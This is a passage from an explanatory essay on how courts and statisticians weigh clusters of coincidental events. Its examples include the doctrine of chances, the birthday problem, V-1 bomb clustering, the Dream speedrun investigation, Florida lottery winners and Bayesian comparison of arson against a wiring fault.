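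Dooley accepted that repeated events are logically relevant to each charge, but held that Vermont's rule generally bars the inference when it concerns human intent. He allowed a different inference, based on the idea that people learn from their mistakes. Someone who has just had two fires at home should be much more careful with cigarettes, so a third is less likely to be due to carelessness. The trial judge had wrongly told the jurors that they could infer from the number of fires that all four were deliberate. But the majority let the convictions stand because the jury had acquitted Vuley of the first two arsons and convicted him of the last two, the pattern that the permitted inference would produce.

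The split verdict is not strong evidence that the jurors reasoned that way. Justice Robinson argued in dissent that they might have decided Vuley was an arsonist and acquitted him of the first two fires because those had more plausible innocent explanations. Investigators had ruled out a cause without human involvement only for the last two. Also, if Vuley was drunk at every fire, he may not have learned much from them.

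The inference permitted in Vermont would not have helped much against Smith. Mundy was the first of the three women to drown, in 1912, so the accidents in 1913 and 1914 could not have led him to take more care with her.

### Utah and Australia

Utah's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine of chances in 2012. Prosecutors had to show that the other incidents were relevant to a genuine dispute, were roughly similar to the charge, were independent of one another, and had happened to the defendant more often than they would to a typical person. In *The Doctrine of Chances is Ready to Be Overturned*, Garland (2021) objected that the doctrine rested on a misunderstanding of probability and often admitted evidence relevant only to propensity.

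The court abandoned the doctrine two years later. In *State v. Green*, Chief Justice Durrant (2023) wrote that it had proved "more confusing than helpful" and noted that both the defendant and the State had asked the court to overturn it. Six women had accused Torrey Green, a college football player, of sexual assault, and he claimed that all of them were lying. The court still upheld the admission of each woman's account, because the ordinary rules of evidence allowed it as rebuttal to that claim. The Utah Attorney General (2023) expected the ruling to make such evidence easier to admit.

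The coincidence in Green's case was between accusations, and the main worry with accusations is copying. A newspaper had reported some of the allegations in 2016, before the State brought charges. But witnesses testified that all six women had told someone about an assault before the first article appeared, so they could not have got the idea from the newspaper.

In Australia, section 98 of the uniform Evidence Acts, which the federal government and several states share, explicitly covers the use of coincidence as evidence. It applies when a party argues that someone did an act or had a state of mind because similar events are unlikely to have occurred by coincidence. The party must give notice, and the court must think that the evidence has "significant probative value". A judge therefore has to consider how much the coincidence proves, though the section does not settle whether the inference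 depends on character.

An early version applied this test only if both the events and their circumstances were substantially similar. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Coincidence evidence* explains that this perversely exempted less similar events, which are usually weaker evidence. The Commission recommended that the section cover evidence based on any similarity in the events or their circumstances, and the federal parliament amended it along those lines in 2008.

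The Australian Law Reform Commission also rejected a proposal to admit only events that were strikingly similar in both respects. It gave the example of someone who makes an insurance claim for an accidental fire after five other fires in three years, each in different circumstances. A requirement of striking similarity would exclude the earlier fires. Yet the differences between them may strengthen the case for arson, because bad wiring could explain five fires in the same fuse box but not five that started in different ways.

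## The argument that clusters should be expected by chance

A jury that hears about six fires in three years is considering one householder, but an insurance company deals with millions. Bad luck that would be astonishing in a household chosen in advance may be almost certain to strike at least one household among millions, and people will hear about the household it strikes.

The classic defence of this view is *Methods for Studying Coincidences*, by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller (1989). They define a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that seem meaningfully related but have no apparent causal connection. They argue that four principles explain most coincidences: hidden causes, the psychology of memory and perception, the many near matches that people count as matches, and the large number of opportunities for something strange to happen.

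Hart gives an example of a hidden cause. Her daughter was in a class at the local primary school with two other children who shared her exact date of birth and the hospital where she was born. Probably only about 20 people in the world fit that description, but all the children in the class were born within the same twelve months, and most were born in the same hospital. This is a shared cause, so Diaconis and Mosteller's list is not purely a list of ways people can misread chance.

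People forget the occasions when nothing happened. Jeane Dixon, an American psychic, became famous for predicting that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and die in office, but she later predicted that Nixon would win instead. She also expected a world war to begin in 1958.

If each of 250 million Americans has a one in a million chance each day of experiencing something remarkable, the expected number of remarkable events is 250 a day, or about 91,000 a year. Diaconis and Mosteller call this the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* explains that even outrageous events become likely if the sample is large enough. The events need not be independent, because expected numbers add up either way. However, the calculation relies on a guess about how many opportunities people have for remarkable experiences, since nobody has counted them.

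Evelyn Marie Adams won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months in 1985 and 1986. Newspapers reported the odds as 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that a particular person would win both jackpots with one ticket for each. Diaconis and Mosteller, as quoted in Singal's *Coincidences* (2004), thought the relevant question was whether any of the millions of people who buy lottery tickets would win twice. According to California Insider's *The Science of Coincidences*, the probability of a double winner somewhere in the United States within four months is better than 1 in 30.

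### Birthdays and near misses

The birthday problem shows how quickly opportunities for coincidence accumulate. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. As Science News' *Classroom Birthdays* explains, 23 people form 253 pairs, and a match between any pair on any date counts.

With *N* people and *c* equally likely birthdays, the probability that nobody matches is roughly

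$$e^{-N^2/2c}.$$

This probability falls to a half when *N* is about 1.2 times the square root of *c*. Diaconis and Mosteller extended the calculation to near matches and to matches between more than two people. If birthdays a day apart also count, each pair has three ways to match instead of one, which is roughly like dividing the number of days in the year by three.

| What counts as a match | People needed for a better than even chance |
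|---|---|
| Two people share a birthday | 23 |
| Two birthdays at most one day apart | 14 |
| Two birthdays at most a week apart | 7 |
| Three people share a birthday | 88 |
| Three people share a day of the month | 18 |

People can also match in more than one way. A group of 16 is enough for an even chance that two people share a birthday, a second trait with 500 equally likely values, or a third with 1,000. Two strangers can compare schools, jobs, relatives and holidays, and they rarely decide beforehand which matches would impress them.

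Asking for a match with one particular person changes the answer. You would need to meet 253 people to have an even chance of finding someone who shares your birthday, which is the same as the number of pairs in a group of 23.

*The rarity of DNA profiles* (2007) applies the distinction to forensic databases. Suppose any two unrelated people have a one in a billion chance of sharing a DNA profile. A search for one suspect's profile among 100,000 unrelated people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a match. But those 100,000 people form about five billion pairs, so we should expect about five matching pairs in the database. It would be a mistake to find one of these pairs and call it a one in a billion event, because that is the chance of a match between two people chosen in advance.

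### Flying bombs

Random events are unevenly spaced in time, just as Newcomb's randomly scattered stars were in the sky. Suppose that accidents follow what statisticians call a Poisson process, happening independently at a constant rate, once every 100 days on average. About 10% of them will occur within ten days of the previous one, so clusters will form by chance alone.

The standard demonstration uses the V-1 flying bombs that Germany launched at London in 1944. Many people thought that the bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke, a British actuary, tested this in 1946 by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting the hits in each. There were 537 hits altogether, or about 0.93 per square. If each bomb was equally likely to land in any square, the Poisson formula gives the expected number of squares with *k* hits as

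$$576 \times \frac{0.93^k e^{-0.93}}{k!}.$$

| Hits in a square | Squares expected | Squares observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

The fit is remarkably good. A random scatter would deviate at least this much from the expected numbers nearly nine times out of ten.

The square in the last row received seven bombs. People living there might understandably have felt singled out, since more than a third of the squares had none. If the bombs fell at random, the chance that at least one of the 576 squares would receive seven or more is about 3%. Someone who looked only at the worst square could therefore report a statistically significant cluster, but they would have chosen that square after seeing the map, and the squares as a whole show no sign of clustering.

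The Germans deliberately aimed at London, but their bombs were too inaccurate to hit a particular neighbourhood reliably. An attack can be deliberate as a whole even though chance determines which streets it hits.

The Austrian biologist Paul Kammerer thought that rare events come in series more often than chance allows, and collected examples of what he called the law of series. Downarowicz and Lacroix (2008), in *The Law of Series*, point out that such a law would need more clustering than a Poisson process produces. Over a period that averages one event, a Poisson process produces no events 37% of the time, so when there is at least one, the expected number is about 1.6. An observer who starts paying attention when the first event occurs therefore tends to see more than the average number, even though the events have no influence on one another.

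Downarowicz and Lacroix also prove that, in a wide class of random processes, almost all sufficiently long sequences of outcomes recur with at least about as much clustering as this, and often with much more. They admit that applying the theorem to everyday life is a stretch, and say that it hardly applies to gambling. Still, it suggests that clusters in real data will often exceed the Poisson prediction without anyone having planned them. (Rates that change over time have the same effect, and are one source of overdispersion.)

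### Correcting for the search

Green and colleagues give a simple example using a calendar. Suppose 1,000 events occur at random in a year, an average of 2.7 a day. The probability that any particular day has eight or more is less than 1%, but the probability that at least one of the 365 days does is over 93%.

Multiplying the probability of eight or more events on a given day, about 0.7%, by 365 gives an expected 2.6 such days a year, so it would be odd to have none. If an administrator noticed one of these days and asked a statistician how likely it was, "less than 1%" would be correct for that day alone, but misleading because the administrator could have noticed any such day in the year.

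This is the simplest search correction. If a cluster has probability *p* of occurring in any one place, and people would have noticed it in any of *N* places, then

$$P(\text{a cluster in at least one place}) \le Np.$$

The inequality, which statisticians call the Bonferroni bound, holds even if the places are not independent. When they overlap, it counts the same cluster more than once, which overstates the probability of a cluster arising by chance and so favors the chance hypothesis.

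Clusters can cross the boundaries of days or months. Suppose a hospital ward has three unexplained deaths in a year, all within a single month. If the deaths are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance that all three fall in January is 1 in 1,728, and the chance that they fall in the same calendar month is 1 in 144. Neither calculation counts three deaths between 20 March and 15 April, which would look just as suspicious.

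A scan statistic solves this problem. The investigator slides a window of fixed length along the whole period, records the highest number of events it ever contains, and calculates how often chance would produce a number at least that high. Any of the three deaths could be the first, and the other two must then occur within the next twelfth of a year. This gives a probability of about 3 × (1/12)², or 1 in 48. Adjusting for windows that run past the end of the year lowers it to 1 in 51, which is 34 times the January figure.

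Investigators can scan maps the same way, using a moving circle instead of an interval. If they try several sizes, they must correct for that too. When the formulas become too complicated to use, they can simulate thousands of random years or maps, search each one exactly as they searched the real data, and count how often the best simulated cluster is at least as impressive as the real one.

No formula can correct for an investigator choosing what counts as a hit after seeing the results. Queen Mary University of London's *Why is the probability of an 'impossible' event so high?* describes a mother who gives birth to her eighth boy, having had no girls. Suppose that 1 in 700 mothers has eight children. The probability that all eight are boys is 1 in 256, so the combined probability is about 1 in 180,000. Only about 1 in 20 British mothers gives birth in a given year, which reduces it to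 about 1 in 4 million. Specifying the day as well reduces it to less than 1 in a billion, but adding such details doesn't make the birth any more surprising. With 15 million mothers in the country, we should expect about four such births a year.

Hart finds the same mistake in claims about the Great Pyramid, where enthusiasts combine lengths, angles, planets and units until two numbers agree. Thousands of other matches would have pleased them just as much.

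The size of the correction depends on how the cluster was discovered. Green and colleagues note that a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 10 million will almost inevitably affect the patients of some medical professional somewhere. If the deaths are what first drew attention to a nurse, the correction should include all the other nurses whose patients might have died. But if police suspected her because she had been stealing drugs, and only then counted the deaths, the correction doesn't need to include the other nurses.

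Even experts can apply the correction to the wrong question. The Bulgarian lottery drew the numbers 4, 15, 23, 24, 35 and 42 on 6 September 2009 and again four days later. Hart says we should expect a repeat in consecutive draws somewhere in the world about every five years. But her own figures, 20,000 draws a year with a 1 in 14 million chance each of repeating the one before, give one repeat every 700 years. She is more convincing when she says that a lottery with 5,000 past draws has over 12 million pairs that might match, which makes a repeat at some point more likely than not. This is the birthday problem again, but it does not explain why the two Bulgarian draws were consecutive.

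The Bulgarian draws were therefore stranger than she suggests, though not strange enough to prove fraud. With 20,000 draws a year, the probability of at least one consecutive repeat in fifty years is about 7%, and other results, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, would have amazed people just as much.

### Dream's luck

In 2020, moderators of a website for speedrunners, who try to finish video games as quickly as possible, used search corrections to investigate a very fast time submitted by Dream, one of the best-known Minecraft players. To finish the game, players need ender pearls, which they can get by trading gold with creatures called piglins, and blaze rods, which they get by killing creatures called blazes. The game decides at random whether a trade yields pearls and whether a kill yields a rod. Another player had noticed that Dream seemed to be getting too many pearls.

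*Dream Investigation Results*, the moderators' report on six of Dream's livestreams, found that he received pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 blazes. *Don't Break The Chain* reproduces these figures. The normal rates are about 5% and 50%, according to PC Gamer's *A brief summary of the cheating scandal surrounding YouTube's biggest Minecraft speedrunner*, so the expected totals were about 12 pearl trades and 152 rods. For a player chosen in advance, the probability of doing at least as well as Dream is about 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 113 billion for the rods.

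But neither Dream nor the streams were chosen in advance. PC Gamer describes the streams as six of his luckiest. The moderators therefore allowed for the chance that someone could have picked a different stretch of his eleven streams, that another player could have been the lucky one, and that the luck could have involved other random features of the game. They also corrected for players stopping once they have enough pearls, which means a batch of trades tends to end with a success. After these corrections, they put the odds against any player being so lucky at 7.5 trillion to 1.

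The moderators counted every trade and every blaze in the six streams, including those in failed attempts. If they had looked only at the record, his defenders could fairly object that record-breaking runs are bound to be lucky.

Dream hired an astrophysicist to write a rival analysis, which put the odds at about 10 million to 1. The moderators rejected it, as Smith reports in *Dream's report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*. The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of 750,000, partly because they disagreed about how much searching to allow for. The gap mattered little, because cheating at video games is much more common than one player in ten million, so chance was a poor explanation even on Dream's figures.

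In 2021 Dream admitted that his game had been running a modification that changed the drop rates, but said he had not known about it at the time. *Dream Admitted to Accidentally Cheating on That Controversial Speedrun* sums up his position in its title. On his account, the modification was a shared cause of the improbable pearl and rod drops. The moderators had been right to reject chance, but their calculations could not show whether he knew about the modification, because it would have produced the same drops either way.

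Dream's intentions did not affect whether the run was valid, since altered drop rates invalidate a run either way. But the announcement reposted in ManaCube's *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results* also mentions the moderators' rule that former cheaters must supply exhaustive proof for any future run, and calling him a cheater required more evidence than the number of pearls.

### The luckiest gamblers in Florida

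The moderators who investigated Dream knew how many trades he had made. Lottery officials, by contrast, know how many prizes a gambler has claimed but not how many losing tickets the gambler bought. When Lawrence Mower, an investigative reporter, asked the head of the Florida Lottery about ten people who had each claimed more than 80 prizes of $600 or more, she replied that they could be lucky.

*Some people have all the luck* (Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2015), which Mower co-wrote, calculates how much these gamblers would have had to spend for that to be plausible. Its main example is Louis Johnson, who had claimed 252 prizes. Of these, 57 were $5,000 prizes from the game Play 4, in which a $1 ticket wins if its four digits match the draw exactly. The chance of winning is 1 in 10,000, so someone would need to buy about 570,000 tickets to expect 57 wins.

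Johnson could reply that he had been lucky and had bought far fewer tickets. Suppose he had bought 175,000, for roughly the price of a house in Florida. His probability of winning at least 57 times would be about 6 in 100 trillion. But Mower noticed Johnson because he had won so often, so the relevant question is whether anybody in Florida would have been that lucky.

To favor the chance explanation as much as possible, Arratia and colleagues supposed that all 19 million residents had each spent $175,000 on Play 4. Multiplying the probability for one person by 19 million gives about one in a million. Even if all of the roughly 320 million people in the United States had spent that much, the probability would be only about 1 in 50,000.

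They then reversed the calculation, fixing the probability at one in a million and calculating the minimum spending needed to reach it. For Johnson's 57 wins alone, that was about $174,000 per person. When they included many of his scratch-card prizes, it rose to at least $2 million.

Most of the gamblers had won several kinds of bet. Someone can place related bets on the same draw, so it is wrong to multiply their probabilities as if the bets were independent. Arratia and colleagues proved that if a gambler never wins two related bets in the same draw, multiplying can only make the result look more probable than it was, which favours the gambler.

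The number of prizes someone won was poor evidence of crime on its own. A compulsive gambler who sold a $175,000 house, spent the money only on one of the easier Play 4 bets and put all his winnings into more tickets could expect to win about 202 prizes before going broke. He would be among the most frequent winners in the history of the Florida Lottery without having committed a crime.

A man from Hollywood, Florida, had claimed 570 prizes, more than twice as many as Johnson. But he bet as much as $212 on a single number, and the lottery recorded a winning $200 bet as 200 prizes. A sample of his tickets suggested that he had won only about six times. If he had spent all of his after-tax winnings on Play 4, the probability of doing so well could have been as high as 1 in 625. Arratia and colleagues concluded that he might just be lucky. This is a little generous, since he could not have spent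 most of that money until after he had won it, but his wins were still far less improbable than Johnson's.

They thought that two of the ten gamblers could plausibly have been lucky. The other eight had either spent implausible sums or done something improper. When Mower questioned them, some confessed to buying winning tickets from other people, which is illegal in Florida. A winner who owes child support or back taxes may prefer $500 or $600 in cash to a $1,000 prize from which the lottery will deduct the debt. Elsewhere, shop clerks have told customers that their winning tickets were worthless and then claimed the prizes themselves. The Florida Lottery stopped sales at more than 30 shops.

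The winning tickets were scattered among customers at random, as they should have been, and certain people then collected them, so nobody had to rig a draw for these people to win so often. The calculations had shown that they could not plausibly have bought as many tickets as their wins would normally require, but a reporter had to find out what they had been doing.

### How many opportunities are too many?

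In the Dream and Florida cases, the corrections had definite limits, such as the number of streams or the population of a state. Without limits, a correction can be used to explain away any improbable result. For example, there may be trillions of other planets where people play Minecraft, and somewhere an honest player may have had exactly Dream's luck, but that hardly makes it likely that Dream is that player.

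*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) describes a fictional lottery in Georgia that has sold over 10 million tickets. The winner, Donna, bought three tickets and is married to John, the lottery's president. His defenders say that someone had to win, and that any stranger with three tickets had the same small chance as Donna. Both points would remain correct even if Donna won every year for a decade.

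A search correction would be a better defence. Suppose that the lottery's senior officials have 100 close friends and relatives who each hold three tickets, and that a win by any of them would cause the same outcry. The chance that one of them wins is then about 1 in 33,000. If we also count 1,000 similar draws in other places and years, the chance rises to 3%, and if we count 100,000 it is about 95%. The facts about Donna are the same in each case, and there is no obvious limit to how many draws we should count.

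Coincider, a website about coincidences, complains that statisticians who appeal to the law of truly large numbers ignore the details of each case. This is unfair to the people who counted Dream's blazes, but it is a reasonable criticism of anyone who says only that rare things happen all the time. The law does not give the number of opportunities or the probability of the event at each one.

Extending the search also brings in more dishonest lotteries. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 draw in 10,000 is rigged in favour of an official's friend or relative. In 100,000 draws, about ten such people will win by fraud and about three by luck. In 1,000 draws, the expected numbers are 0.1 and 0.03. The odds are a little over 3 to 1 in favour of fraud in both cases, because both expected numbers grow in proportion to the number of draws.

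## The argument that a cluster counts only against rival explanations

People who hold the third view would judge every cluster by comparing rival explanations, just as the odds in the rigged lotteries came from comparing fraud with luck. However improbable a cluster is by chance, it is evidence of design only if design would make it more probable.

Elliott Sober, one of the three philosophers who objected to Dembski's filter, defends this view in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone sends a valet to fetch one of two urns. In the first, 2% of the balls are white, and in the second, only 0.0001% are. A ball drawn at random from the urn he brings is white. This had only a 2% chance if he brought the first urn, yet it is excellent evidence that he did, because it would be 20,000 times less likely with the second.

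The principle behind the example is called the law of likelihood. Evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if and only if

$$P(E \mid H_1) > P(E \mid H_2).$$

The law alone is not enough to decide which hypothesis to believe, since that also depends on the prior odds. Sober concludes that evidence only supports one hypothesis over another, except when a hypothesis completely rules out what was observed. A single tail, for example, shows that a coin is not double-headed, whatever the alternatives are.

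### Low probabilities and false theories

If a theory implies that something cannot happen, and it happens, the theory is false. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. A weaker version seems just as reasonable: if a theory implies that something almost certainly won't happen, and it happens, the theory is almost certainly false. Anyone who rejects chance simply because the odds against a cluster were a million to one is using this weaker version.

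The weaker version is invalid, as Dembski's critics pointed out, but Sober finds that even opponents of design arguments use it. For example, the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed rejecting any theory that implies life had less than a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of arising on Earth, where 100 billion billion is roughly the number of planets in the universe.

Bayes' rule, written for a single hypothesis H and an observation O, shows what such arguments leave out:

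$$P(H \mid O) = P(O \mid H) \times \frac{P(H)}{P(O)}.$$

Even if P(O | H) is one in a million, H will remain probable if P(O), the overall probability of the observation, is about as low. P(O) is the average of the observation's probability under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' prior probabilities, so calculating it requires considering how probable the observation is under H's rivals.

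An improbable observation also need not count even slightly against the theory. The white ball was improbable if the valet brought the first urn, yet drawing it made it more likely that he had brought that urn. Ronald Fisher, who did much to popularise significance tests, wrote that after such a result either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is untrue. Sober accepts that one of the two must be the case, but denies that this is evidence against the theory.

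### Three fires

Suppose a landlord owns ten buildings and three of them catch fire in one year. Each building ordinarily has a 1 in 500 chance of a fire in any year, so if the fires are independent, the probability of exactly three is about 1 in a million.

An investigator considers two other explanations, a shared fault and arson. The fault might be bad wiring that the same electrician installed in all ten buildings. If it raises each building's annual chance of a fire to 5%, the chance of three fires in a year is about 1%. The investigator guesses that the chance would be 20% if someone was setting fire to the landlord's buildings. Before the fires, she would have put the probability of a serious shared fault at 1% and of arson at 0.1%.

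With more than two hypotheses, the simplest method is to multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of three fires | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.989 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.3% |
| Shared fault | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 33% |
| Arson | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 66% |

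We can check this by imagining a million such landlords. About 10,000 of them have the fault, and 100 of those have three fires. Another 1,000 have an arsonist, and 200 of those have three fires. Of the remaining 989,000, about one has three fires. So of the 301 landlords with three fires, about two thirds have an arsonist.

If the investigator had left out one ordinary explanation and considered only chance and arson, her reasonable suspicion of arson would have become near certainty, with a probability of 99.5%.

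If the probability of the fires occurring by chance were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the probability of arson would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, because chance is already effectively ruled out. The remaining question is whether arson or the wiring caused the fires.

The answer depends on the prior probabilities. Suppose the buildings are old and the electrician had a poor reputation, so the investigator starts with a 5% probability of a shared fault and 94.9% for chance. After the fires, the probability of arson is 28.5% and that of a shared fault is 71%. With either set of figures, she can rule out chance but can't establish intent.

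There may also be explanations she has not thought of. Perhaps a roofer had been using a blowtorch carelessly on several of the buildings. If she gives this a prior probability of 0.5%, subtracted from the prior for chance, and thinks it would lead to three fires 5% of the time, the probability of arson falls from 66% to 36%. The odds of arson against bad wiring are still 2 to 1.

### What would an arsonist do?

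The 20% is the most questionable number in the calculation. Fire services keep records of how often buildings burn, but not of how arsonists targeting this landlord behave. The main objection to the comparative view is that an investigator can pick this number after seeing the fires, and so make design look as well supported as she likes.

It is often unclear how probable an event would be if a conspiracy theory were true. On 11 September 2001, the BBC reported the collapse of a third tower at the World Trade Center about 20 minutes before it happened, which some people took as evidence that the BBC was part of a plot. Szymanek (2016), in *Coincidence, Probability, Cognitive Error*, asks how anyone could calculate the probability of such a report if there had been a plot. He still grants that the conspiracy explains the report better than chance does, and rejects it because it was so improbable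 beforehand. That concession is too generous, because people secretly planning to demolish a building have good reasons not to announce it on television in advance.

Sober makes a similar complaint about intelligent design. If someone proposes that a designer wanted the eye to have exactly the features we observe, a defender of evolution can just as easily propose that natural selection produced exactly those features, and neither will have learned anything. Sober therefore requires independent evidence about the designer's aims and abilities. We have plenty of it for Mount Rushmore, since we know that people like to carve famous faces and have the tools to do it.

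*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that this requirement is too strict because it would rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. It also argues that design arguments in biology are testable but fail the test.

The disagreement matters more when the proposed designer is a god than when it is a landlord suspected of arson. An investigator may know nothing about what a particular suspect wants, but she knows a great deal about what people want in general and how they go about getting it, including that owners sometimes burn buildings for the insurance.

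This knowledge about motives allows her to calculate the 20% instead of guessing it. She can list the kinds of arsonist there might be, estimate how likely each would be to cause three fires in the landlord's buildings, and take a weighted average. Suppose that, before the fires, half of the probability of arson belongs to the landlord himself, a quarter to somebody with a grudge against him, and a quarter to a vandal who sets fires all over town. The probabilities of three fires are 30%, 20% and 0.1% respectively. The average is

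$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.001 \approx 0.2.$$

Proving that somebody intended a cluster does not identify who intended it. The landlord accounts for about three quarters of the probability of arson, so even on the original figures, where that probability is 66%, there is only about a 50% chance that he set the fires.

Assumptions about the arsonist's method also affect the probability of arson. Suppose that 90% of arsonists use petrol, that a laboratory can find traces of it after 90% of the fires in which they do, and that it finds none after any of the three fires. If the tests are independent, an arsonist who used petrol would leave no detectable traces in all three only one time in a thousand. The investigator can still suppose that this arsonist used matches and newspaper, but arsonists who don't use petrol account for only 10% of the prior probability of arson.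 The probability of arson therefore falls from 66% to about 17%. Each time she changes her account of the arsonist to fit the evidence, she is left with less of the prior probability.

A hypothesis is harder to fit to evidence that has not been collected yet. Suppose that before anyone inspects the seven undamaged buildings, the investigator records an 80% chance of finding scorched wiring in at least one of them if a shared electrical fault caused the fires, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the inspectors find none, the odds of arson against a fault rise from 2:1 to 9:1, and the probability of arson becomes about 90%. If they do find some, it drops to 20%. Because the investigator recorded her estimates in advance, she cannot claim afterwards that scorched wiring is just what a clever arsonist would have left behind.

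### Why some improbable events are surprising

Szymanek describes two people who each secretly write down a number from 1 to 1,000. If they choose independently and at random, the probability that both write 871 is one in a million, the same as the probability that the first writes 327 and the second writes 786. But only the matching numbers would make anyone wonder whether they had cheated.

The likelihood ratio is the same whether we describe the event as a match on 871 or as a match of any kind. If the two people chose independently, a match of any kind has a probability of one in a thousand, and a match on 871 has a probability of one in a million. If the second person copied the first, a match of some kind is certain, and a match on 871 has a probability of one in a thousand. Copying makes the event a thousand times more probable under either description. A detail that is equally improbable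 under both hypotheses cancels out, as the date of the eighth boy's birth would.

Whether to believe that they copied still depends on the circumstances. Szymanek notes that a match between two people sitting at the same desk is much more suspicious than one between two people in separate rooms. The number also matters, because people don't choose numbers at random. A match on 777 would be less suspicious than one on 871.

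The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed in *Probability and Evidence* (1982) that an improbable event is surprising when it makes us doubt our assumptions about the circumstances in which it happened. On his account, this requires another view of the circumstances that we thought unlikely but not absurd, and that would make the event much more probable. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *Randomness and Coincidences* (2001), likewise connect people's intuitions about coincidences to evidence about the process that produced the coincidences.

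Another of Szymanek's examples supports Horwich. A grandfather hands out 20 sweets at random to five grandchildren. The probability that each gets exactly four is 0.32%. The probability that they get 3, 5, 4, 2 and 6, in that order, is about 0.10%. The even split is about three times as probable, but it is the one that would arouse suspicion, because a grandfather who wanted to be fair would produce it every time.

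The same reasoning applies to testimony. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that a witness does not lose credibility by reporting an outcome that is improbable only because it is specific, such as the winning number in a fair lottery. If the lottery has a million tickets and the witness misreads the winning number 1% of the time, her report that ticket 483,920 won is still 99% likely to be right, because a random misreading would very rarely produce that particular number. But if 1% of losers would falsely claim to have won, someone's claim to have won has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. The two reported outcomes are equally improbable, but a motive to lie makes false reports of a personal win much more common.

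Surprise is an imperfect guide, since it depends on which alternatives come to mind. Szymanek observes that most people would see nothing odd about a lottery draw of 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, but a mathematician would recognise consecutive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The pattern is real, but it would be evidence of fraud only if people who rig lotteries are especially likely to choose Fibonacci numbers.

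Some people feel that a striking enough event calls for an explanation even if nobody can suggest one. If they are right, a cluster could be evidence of something other than chance before anyone had thought of a rival explanation, but philosophers disagree about this. Roger White (2007), in *Does Origins of Life Research Rest on a Mistake?*, argues that even if life was very unlikely to arise by chance, this is no reason to think that some blind process made it likely. A blind process could just as well have favoured a lifeless outcome, whereas an agent might have wanted life in particular. Dan Baras (2022), in *Calling for Explanation*, is more sceptical of the idea that striking events call for explanation, and treats the phrase as a sometimes misleading figure of speech.

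White's argument has less force for the landlord's fires, because we already know that bad wiring starts fires and do not need to imagine blind processes that happen to favour them.

The feeling that a striking cluster must have some explanation is also easy to make sense of. Before anyone suspected the latex in the feeding equipment in Toronto, doctors knew that hospitals change their supplies and procedures all the time, and that some of these changes do harm. They could reasonably give some prior probability to an unidentified shared cause, and expect such a cause to produce clusters more often than chance would. That gave them a good reason to look for a shared cause, but not to suspect a nurse.

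### Sea levels and bread prices

Two events can have a common cause and still be a coincidence. Bhogal's *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* discusses an example from the philosopher Tamar Lando, in which the only two people in a supermarket aisle are wearing the same red Nike high-tops from the 1980s. Nike made both pairs, but it is still a coincidence that the two people met. This is awkward for the view that events are a coincidence only if neither caused the other and nothing caused both.

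A shared factor is a serious rival only if it makes the cluster more probable than it would otherwise have been. Nike's decision to make the shoes does not explain why two people wearing them were in the same aisle at the same time. The landlord's buildings may all draw power from the same grid, and none of them would have had an electrical fire without electricity. But the grid also supplies the rest of the town, so it does not explain why three of his buildings burned in one year.

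Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed that improbable coincidences must have a common cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains, the principle appeared in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. It applies to two kinds of event, A and B, that occur together more often than they would if they were independent:

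$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A) \times P(B).$$

Reichenbach held that if two events, A and B, are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, C, that makes each of them more probable. A and B are independent once we know whether C occurred.

The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but almost always together. Suppose the underground pressure is high one hour in ten, and each geyser then has a 90% chance of erupting. At other times, neither erupts. Each geyser erupts in 9% of hours, so if they were independent, both would erupt in 0.8% of hours. In fact, both erupt in 8.1% of them. But if we know the pressure is high, we learn nothing more about one geyser from seeing the other erupt.

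Reichenbach's common causes include people who act on purpose. But either an arsonist or an incompetent electrician could be the common cause of a series of fires, so Reichenbach's principle could rule out chance without establishing design.

Sober does not think a cluster can always rule out chance either. His counterexample, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001), is that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising. San Pedro's reassessment, which has the same main title, reproduces Sober's illustrative figures.

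| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Each quantity is above its average in half of the years, so if they were independent, we would expect both to be above average in a quarter of the years. Instead, both are above average in half. Their correlation coefficient is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet each could be rising for unrelated local reasons. Sober argues that we should instead use the law of likelihood, which compares how probable the match would be with a common cause and with separate causes. Two quantities that were each going to rise anyway will match very well even if they are unconnected.

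San Pedro describes two replies. Kevin Hoover, an economist and philosopher, distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the underlying probabilities, and denies that Sober's figures show such a correlation. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, accepts that the correlation is genuine but attributes it to mixing data from different periods. If sea levels and bread prices are independent within each of two periods but both are higher in the later one, they will be correlated in the combined data.

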